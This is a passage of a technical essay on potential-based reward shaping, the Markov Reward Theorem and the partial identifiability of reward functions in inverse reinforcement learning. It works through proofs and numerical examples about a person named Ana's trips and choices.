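Without discounting, the potential of the last state keeps its full weight however long the history gets. It doesn't affect the long-run average reward per step, because a bounded potential divided by the number of steps goes to 0. But it can change the order of policies with the same average. Suppose Ana earns 1 per day in either of two towns, except that she earns −2 on the day she moves. Staying keeps her total 3 higher from then on, so staying is better under Bowling and colleagues' rule. If the other town has a potential of 5 and her own has 0, moving earns an extra 5, and her total stays 2 higher than if she hadn't moved.

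### The 1999 theorem

Ng and colleagues consider MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a constant discount factor. If the discount factor is 1, they also assume that there is an absorbing state, which every policy reaches with probability 1 from any other state. The agent can never leave the absorbing state and earns no further reward there. This assumption excludes cases like Ana's two towns.

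Under these conditions, adding potential-based shaping rewards never changes the set of optimal policies. The proof uses Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

1. By definition, Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′.
2. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right: Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
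3. This is the equation from step 1 for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Only one function satisfies that equation, so the optimal values under the shaped reward are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).
4. Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s, the same actions are best.

Without discounting, the proof also needs the absorbing state to have a potential of 0, which we can arrange by shifting all potentials equally.

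Shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), so the gap between any two policies that start in s stays the same. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the original one. If the potential of each state equals its optimal value, the optimal values under the shaped reward are all 0, so designers can look for a good potential by estimating the optimal values. For the grid, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, because an attempted move succeeds about 80% of the time.

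The theorem also shows that F must be potential-based to guarantee that optimal policies are preserved. If it is not, then for some transition probabilities and reward function, every policy that is optimal with F added is suboptimal for the original task. Suppose two routes lead from Ana's home to her office, one through a park and one past a bakery, and both take two steps. F adds a total of 3 to the park route and nothing to the bakery route. No potential could do this, because the routes have the same start, end and length. Now let the reward function give a total of 1 to the bakery route and 0 to the park route. The bakery route is better under the original rewards, but with F added the park route wins by 3 to 1.

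Potential-based shaping is necessary only if the optimal policies must be preserved across all environments and rewards. If the bakery route were worth 10 more than the park route, a bonus of 3 for the park would not change which route is optimal. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, similarly says that potential-based shaping covers all permissible additions only if the transition probabilities can be arbitrary. In a given environment, many other changes may also preserve the optimal policies.

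The course notes also wrongly describe multiplying the reward by a constant as a special case of potential-based shaping. Doubling every reward means adding F = R, and R is usually not potential-based. Doubling still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The necessity part says that if F is not potential-based, adding it can change the optimal policies for some reward function, which need not be the one that F doubles. Ng and colleagues list positive scaling as a separate transformation.

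### Shaping and initial values

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can change how quickly an agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first released in 2003) proves that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting with different initial Q-values.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it changes Q(s, a) by a fixed fraction of the error

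r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with some table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. If they have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

For example, let γ = 0.9, r = 1, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s′) = 10, and let Q₀ be 0 everywhere. The learner with shaping receives a reward of 1 + 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 8, and its estimates are all 0, so its error is 8. The learner without shaping receives a reward of 1, and its estimates are 10 for s′ and 2 for s, so its error is also 1 + 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 8. After the update, their estimates for s still differ by Φ(s), so the same argument applies to the next step.

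The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. They might always choose the action with the highest estimate, choose it except for occasional random moves, or use a softmax policy. The potential raises the estimates of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must have the same sequence of experiences. I don't think this is a serious restriction for Wiewiora's learners. They choose their first action with the same probabilities, and if they have the same first experience, they make the same update. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so any given learning run is equally likely for both. The equivalence doesn't cover agents that learn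 a model of their environment, and the paper cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which certain kinds of shaping provably speed up such agents.

For an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends changing the initial estimates instead of shaping the reward. With continuous states, shaping may still be useful, because the designer can use any function as the potential, even if the agent has only a limited representation of the state.

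The equivalence also means that a bad potential can slow learning. When an agent searches for a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial estimates keep this growth polynomial.

Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25 × 25 grid in which each state's potential is its optimal value, so the shaped reward is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. If all action-value estimates start at 0, trying the best action leaves its estimate at 0, and the agent can't distinguish it from untried actions. If the estimates start slightly below 0, the estimate for the best action rises above the others as soon as the agent tries it.

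### Why the two theorems are compatible

Suppose Ana is planning a two-day trip and uses a discount factor of 0.9. If she goes to the coast, she spends the first day travelling, for a reward of 0, and the second on the beach, for a reward of 10. If she goes to the city, the rewards for the two days are 5 and 3. We now give the coast a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. Arriving at the coast then adds 0.9 · 10 = 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10.

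| Trip and reward function | First day | Second day | Return after one day | Return of the whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| City, original | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Coast, shaped | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| City, shaped | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7.7 |

Shaping doesn't change the return of either whole trip, so the coast is still better. But it reverses the comparison after one day, from 0 versus 5 to 9 versus 5.

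The Markov Reward Theorem applies to preferences over all finite histories, so Ana must also rank trips that stop after one day. Under the original reward, she prefers one day in the city to one day of travelling, but under the shaped reward she prefers the reverse. The shaped reward therefore represents a different preference relation, which also satisfies the five axioms. Ng and colleagues compare policies only by their complete returns, and both rewards give the same comparisons.

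This difference matters if a storm might end the trip early. Suppose there is an even chance that Ana has to go home after the first day. Under the original reward, the coast is worth ½ · 9 = 4.5 and the city is worth 5 + ½ · 2.7 = 6.35, so she should choose the city. But if the shaped rewards stop when the trip does, the coast is worth 9 with or without a storm, and an agent that maximises them will choose the coast.

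To apply the 1999 theorem correctly, we have to include going home early as a transition to a terminal state with a potential of 0. The shaping reward for that transition is −10, or −9 after discounting, which cancels the 9 for reaching the coast, so the coast is worth 4.5 again.

Skalse and colleagues consider preferences over lotteries of endless histories that can occur in a given MDP, with a constant discount factor below 1. They prove that these preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling, arbitrary changes to transitions that the agent can never reach, and shaping with a potential that has the same value k at every initial state. Such shaping lowers every complete return by k, which is the same as adding the constant −k to all utilities. We can spread this constant over the transitions in many ways, because no preference about unfinished histories determines how much each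 step should get. This freedom disappears once Ana also compares unfinished histories, including a single transition against no transition at all.

Under Bowling and colleagues' rule for endless policies, unfinished histories can break ties. Suppose all original rewards are 0, and one policy takes the agent to state A and another takes it to state B, with the agent staying forever in whichever state it reaches. The policies are equally good. Let γ = ½, and let B have a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. After n steps, the shaped return is 0 for the policy that leads to A and (½)ⁿ for the policy that leads to B. Both returns approach 0, but the second is higher for every n, so the rule ranks the policy that leads to B strictly higher. If the original returns approach different limits, shaping can't reverse the ranking.

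### Rewards that don't depend on the next state

A shaping reward depends on the potential of the next state, but a transition in Bowling and colleagues' main setting includes only an observation and an action.

This isn't a problem in a deterministic environment, because the state and the action determine the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that every kind of potential-based shaping is then possible. Ana's trip is deterministic, since deciding to go to the coast always takes her there.

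When the next state depends on chance, we can replace its potential with the expected value, so the shaping reward is γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This has the same effect on every policy's expected return, but it makes the reward depend on the environment. If Ana reaches the coast with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at home, the shaping reward for setting out is 0.9 · 0.8 · 10 = 7.2, but if the probability is 0.5, the reward is 4.5. Bowling and colleagues define goals without mentioning any environment, so Ana couldn't know which number to use.

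Delaying the γΦ(s′) term by one step, until the agent has observed the next state, doesn't help either. The delayed term must be Φ(s′), because the extra step of discounting already multiplies it by γ. But the reward for that step also includes −Φ(s′) for leaving s′, so the two terms cancel and the only shaping left is the initial −Φ(s₀).

We can also include the next state in the transition, since Bowling and colleagues state their axioms for any countable set of transitions. The shaped reward is then a Markov reward in any environment. The reward remains unique up to scale because Ana's preferences still cover unfinished histories.

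### Reward as notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho compare rewards to language. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" differ in grammar but describe the same event. Similarly, two reward functions can use different numbers to express the same preferences. Abel and Ho therefore treat the numbers as syntax and the preferences as their meaning.

The preferences a reward function expresses also depend on how the rewards are combined. Without discounting, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 total 5 and the rewards 3, 0, 0, 0 total 3, so the first sequence is better. With a discount factor of ½, the totals are 2 and 3, so the second is better.

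Reward functions that express the same preferences can still differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho note that much research on rewards has been about computation rather than which goals rewards can express. Markov rewards, for example, work well with dynamic programming. Shaping also has a computational benefit, since a good potential can help an agent learn the same optimal policy sooner.

Whether two reward functions mean the same thing depends on which preferences we take them to represent. If Ana compares only complete trips, the original and shaped rewards for the coast and the city express the same goal. But if she also compares trips cut short after a day, the two rewards express different goals, and only the original expresses hers.

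## What comparisons and behaviour reveal about the reward function

Bowling and colleagues' algorithm finds Ana's rewards by asking her about gambles. An observer who can't ask her may still have a list of her choices between pairs of histories, or a record of what she did. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even with unlimited data, many reward functions may fit equally well, and Skalse and colleagues worked out which ones.

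### Grouping the rewards that fit

Each kind of evidence can be treated as a function f of the reward function. If R is the true reward function, f(R) is what the observer would see given unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this evidence can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The function f therefore sorts reward functions into groups that produce the same evidence, and the observer can at best identify the group that contains R.

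Different rewards can give the same result when we compute something from them, such as an optimal policy. The evidence is good enough for a given use if any two rewards that produce the same evidence also give the same result. The observer can then pick any reward that fits the evidence and get the same result as with the true one.

Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a constant discount factor below 1 and rewards that may depend on the next state. A complete history starts in an initial state and never ends, though it may stay in a terminal state forever. A partial history is finite, can start in any state and may have length zero.

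### Changes that leave the evidence the same

We can describe a group by the changes that lead from one of its members to the others. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping are two such changes. A potential is k-initial if it has the same value k in every initial state, and zero-initial if that value is 0. Skalse and colleagues also need these:

- S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same.
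- A mask changes the rewards of some transitions arbitrarily. The transitions may be impossible, or they may be unreachable, meaning that no history from an initial state ever includes them.
- A zero-preserving monotonic change keeps the order of the rewards for single transitions and keeps every reward of 0 at 0. Turning 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 50 is an example.
- An optimality-preserving change keeps the same set of best actions in every state. Formally, some function Ψ must satisfy E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. Ψ(s) is then the new optimal value of s.

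For an example of S′-redistribution, suppose Ana has a free day. She can visit a museum, for a reward of 6, or take an old bus to the coast. The bus gets there with probability 0.8, for a reward of 10, and otherwise breaks down, for a reward of 0. Either way, the day then ends. The expected reward for taking the bus is 8. If we change the 10 to 9 and the 0 to 4, it is

0.8 · 9 + 0.2 · 4 = 8,

so the expected return of every policy stays the same.

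The table lists the changes to the reward function that each kind of evidence cannot rule out. In a noisy comparison, Ana chooses between two histories with probabilities proportional to exp(β · return), so she makes more mistakes when the returns are close. A Boltzmann-rational policy is the softmax policy for the optimal values Q\*(s, a). A maximum-entropy policy maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus.

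| Evidence | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Returns of partial histories | mask of impossible transitions |
| Returns of complete histories | zero-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of partial histories | mask of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | k-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions |
| Exact comparisons of partial histories | always positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions; in some environments, all zero-preserving monotonic changes too |
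| Exact comparisons of complete histories | at least k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete histories | k-initial shaping, positive scaling, mask of unreachable transitions |
| Optimal policy | optimality-preserving changes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | shaping, S′-redistribution |
| Maximum-entropy policy | shaping, S′-redistribution |

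The entry for optimal policies assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without this assumption, a reward of 0 everywhere would fit any behaviour. For exact comparisons of complete histories, Skalse and colleagues give only a lower bound on the set of changes to the reward that leave the comparisons the same, and they know that some environments allow more.

### From noisy comparisons to rewards

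Noisy comparisons of partial histories reveal the reward of every possible transition. The proof uses just one comparison for each transition t:

1. Let Ana choose between t and the history of length zero in the state where t starts. Their returns are R(t) and 0.
2. She chooses t with probability P = exp(βR(t)) / (1 + exp(βR(t))).
3. Dividing by 1 − P gives P / (1 − P) = exp(βR(t)), so R(t) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)).

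If β = 1 and she prefers a short walk to no walk 88% of the time, the walk has a reward of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Impossible transitions appear in no comparison, so their rewards can be anything.

Ana would reveal less if she never made mistakes. Suppose she always prefers the coast to the museum and the museum to a breakdown. She would give the same answers if the coast were worth 7 instead of 10, but the expected reward for taking the bus would then be 5.6, making the museum the better choice. Exact comparisons of partial histories are therefore not always enough to find an optimal policy when chance is involved. They can be enough if activities can follow one another. With a discount factor of ½, someone who is indifferent between one hike and two boat trips in a row must value the hike at exactly 1.5 times a boat trip.

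The extra information in noisy comparisons depends on the exact pattern of the mistakes, and other patterns may not reveal how much better one history is than another. The observer also has to know β, because without it the formula in step 3 gives only the product βR(t), which leaves the scale of the rewards unknown.

### Why unfinished histories make the difference

If Ana compares only complete histories, the same formula gives the differences between their returns. If two rewards R and R′ both fit all her answers, then the return G′ of every complete history under R′ is its return G under R minus a constant k.

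Take a partial history h that leads from an initial state to s in n steps, and let x be any continuation from s. The complete return is G(h) + γⁿG(x) under R, and G′(h) + γⁿG′(x) under R′. Since these differ by k,

G(x) − G′(x) = (k − G(h) + G′(h)) / γⁿ.

The right side doesn't contain x, so the difference is the same for every continuation from s. We can call it Φ(s). Now let x start with a transition from s to s′. The difference Φ(s) must then equal R − R′ for that transition plus γΦ(s′), which gives

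R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The two rewards therefore differ by shaping, except on transitions that no history from an initial state includes.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that much less ambiguity remains if histories can end. By their Proposition B.1, if Ana's preferences satisfy additivity, her preferences over lotteries of finite histories from one start state determine all her preferences over lotteries of histories that she can reach from there. The proof is the same subtraction as in the mountain hut example.

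In both results, Ana judges only histories that begin at the start. Proposition B.1 differs in that she can also judge the first part of a history by itself. This matters because, in the choice between the coast and the city, only such unfinished trips distinguished the shaped rewards from the original ones.

This works only if Ana has preferences about stopping early. She probably has them for a trip, but she may have no idea how much she values a chess game that stops after ten moves.

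### From behaviour to rewards

A Boltzmann-rational policy leaves open both shaping and S′-redistribution. We can see why by working backwards from the action probabilities to the reward.

1. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions a and b in state s is exp(β · (Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b))). Its logarithm, divided by β, is the difference between their optimal values.
2. The policy therefore fixes the differences within each state but not the overall level. If R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy, then Q₂\*(s, a) = Q₁\*(s, a) − Φ(s) for some function Φ.
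3. Shaping R₁ with the potential Φ also lowers its optimal values by Φ(s). After this shaping, both rewards have the same optimal values.
4. By the equation for Q\* from the proof of the 1999 theorem, two rewards with the same optimal values must also give every action the same expected reward. They may still divide it differently among the next states, which is S′-redistribution.

With β = 1, Ana takes the bus 88% of the time, so the observer can infer that the bus is worth 2 more than the museum. The observer can't tell from her choices whether the coast and the breakdown are worth 10 and 0 or 9 and 4. The same argument applies to a maximum-entropy policy, except that the optimal values include the entropy bonus.

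### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Rewards that produce the same Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy differ only in these ways, so an observer of such an agent can recover its whole ranking of policies. This guarantee doesn't extend to using the recovered reward in another environment or with another discount factor.

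An optimal agent reveals less about its preferences. If Ana always goes to her favourite of three restaurants, we can't tell which of the other two she likes better. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this problem arises in every environment except those with one state and two actions. The reward an observer infers still gives the right optimal policies, which is enough for someone who only wants to act as well as Ana.

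The observer can also make some wrong assumptions without harm. Assuming the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational agent only rescales the rewards. More generally, if Ana takes every action sometimes and her most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, an observer who wrongly assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. An observer who assumes that she always acts optimally has no such tolerance for error.

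### Using the reward in a new environment

Suppose the bus now reaches the coast only half the time. With rewards of 10 and 0, taking it is worth 5, so Ana should go to the museum. With 9 and 4, it is worth 6.5, so she should take the bus. Both pairs of rewards fit everything she did when the bus was more reliable, but they now imply different actions.

In principle, the error has no limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's transition probabilities change, we can choose any number as its expected reward in the new environment and find a reward function that fits the old behaviour and produces that number. If the probabilities change only slightly, the reward function may need extreme values. For example, if the bus's chance of reaching the coast falls from 0.8 to 0.79, rewards of 50 for the coast and −160 for a breakdown still give the bus an expected reward of 8 in the old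 environment, but 5.9 in the new one, which is less than the museum's 6.

Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that a nearly correct model of the environment would lead to nearly correct policies, but they did not analyse this case. Their 2024 results give no such guarantee. To state them, they needed a way to measure the distance between two rewards. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs rank policies in opposite ways. One version of their measure has three steps:

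1. Choose any policy, let V(s) be its value in state s, and replace each reward by E[R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]. This removes the effects of shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide all the resulting numbers by the length of the vector they form, unless they are all 0. This removes the scale.
3. Take half the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. If it is small, someone who uses one reward to choose between policies can't lose much as measured by the other.

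For Ana's free day, we can choose the policy of always going to the museum, so V = 6 at home. With the reliable bus, the adjusted reward for taking it is 8 − 6 = 2 under both reward functions, so the distance between them is 0. With the unreliable bus, the adjusted rewards are 5 − 6 = −1 under one function and 6.5 − 6 = 0.5 under the other. After step 2, these are opposites, so the distance is 1, the largest possible.

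Skalse and Abate prove that the same happens after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. Whatever behaviour the observer has seen, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is as close to 1 as we like. This is a worst-case result, and an algorithm that prefers small numbers would be very unlikely to choose 50 and −160 for a bus trip. But 9 and 4 are ordinary values, and they led to the wrong choice when the bus became much less reliable.

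Another possible remedy is to allow only rewards that don't depend on the next state. S′-redistribution by itself then changes nothing, but Skalse and Abate point out that shaping and S′-redistribution can together add γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, which doesn't depend on the next state. So even with this restriction, a Boltzmann-rational policy doesn't always reveal as much as noisy comparisons of complete histories, although Skalse and colleagues infer that it would. The added term depends on the transition probabilities, so the reward can still be wrong when they change.

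### Changing or misjudging the discount

Shaping is harmless only if its discount factor matches the one that the agent uses. Suppose an observer learns a reward that differs from the true one by shaping with γ₁, and then uses it with γ₂. We can write the added reward as

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is harmless, but the rest is an unwanted bonus for entering s′. In the earlier choice between the coast and the city, the discount factor was 0.9 and the coast had a potential of 10. If we lower the discount factor to ½, the bonus for reaching the coast is (0.9 − ½) · 10 = 4. The coast trip is worth 5 and the city trip 6.5 under the true rewards, but the shaped rewards raise the coast trip to 9, so an agent that uses them wrongly chooses the coast.

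If the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89, a potential of 10 gives a bonus of only 0.1. But the old behaviour fits potentials of any size, so Skalse and Abate again find distances of up to 1 after any change in the discount, unless the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

The observer can also be wrong about Ana's discount from the start. Suppose it is ½ but the observer assumes 0.9, and her choices show that the city trip is worth 1.5 more to her than the coast trip. An observer who already knows every reward except the one for the beach calculates 7.7 for the city trip and subtracts 1.5 to get 6.2 for the coast trip. Dividing by 0.9 gives the beach day a reward of about 6.9, when it is really 10, so the observer mistakes Ana's impatience for a weaker liking for the beach.

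In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if an observer assumes the wrong discount when inferring a reward from behaviour, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies, whichever discount one uses afterwards. This is true whether the observer models the agent as optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy. Wrong transition probabilities can cause the same error. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounts surprising, because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

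#### Hyperbolic discounting

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers someone who discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so her first three weights are 1, ½ and ⅓. The reward is −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later. Before she buys the membership, this plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

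What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute agent keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. The paper defines a softmax version of each agent for environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

The behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents does not distinguish between reward functions that differ by a generalised form of shaping, which again shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. The corresponding change in the rewards has no simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of the episode.

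This ambiguity matters if we want to know what Ana should do with a constant discount γ. She gives rewards now a weight of 1 and rewards at the next step a weight of ½. If γ is not ½, then in any of these environments where some action affects the chance of reaching some non-terminal state, another reward fits her behaviour just as well but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds for all three kinds of agent and any true rewards, even if the observer knows exactly how she discounts. The paper leaves open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong kind of discounting, such as a constant discount for someone who discounts hyperbolically.

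### Observing several environments

An observer who has seen Ana choose with both the reliable and the unreliable bus can rule out many rewards. Let c, b and m be the rewards for the coast, the breakdown and the museum. If she is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, her choices reveal that taking the bus is worth 2 more than the museum in one case and 1 less in the other:

0.8c + 0.2b − m = 2
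0.5c + 0.5b − m = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3 · (c − b) = 3, so the coast is worth 10 more than a breakdown. The museum must then be worth 6 more than a breakdown. This rules out 9 and 4. The observer still doesn't know b, but adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't affect her choice, whatever the probabilities are, so the observer can now predict what she would do with any other bus. If the bus could also arrive late, the observer would have a fourth reward to find and would need to see her choose under a third set of probabilities.

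Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity about the reward for maximum-entropy agents whose rewards depend only on the state and the action. Within one environment, an observer can also narrow down the reward further by combining different kinds of evidence. The optimal values of all actions rule out shaping but not S′-redistribution, while the returns of complete histories rule out S′-redistribution but still allow some shaping.

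However, even a complete ranking of policies in every environment may not determine the reward. In an example from Skalse and Abate, only one action in one state earns a reward, which is 1 or ½ depending on the next state. Swapping these two numbers doesn't change the ranking in any environment, because policies rank higher the more often they take this action in that state, with later uses counting less because of the discount.
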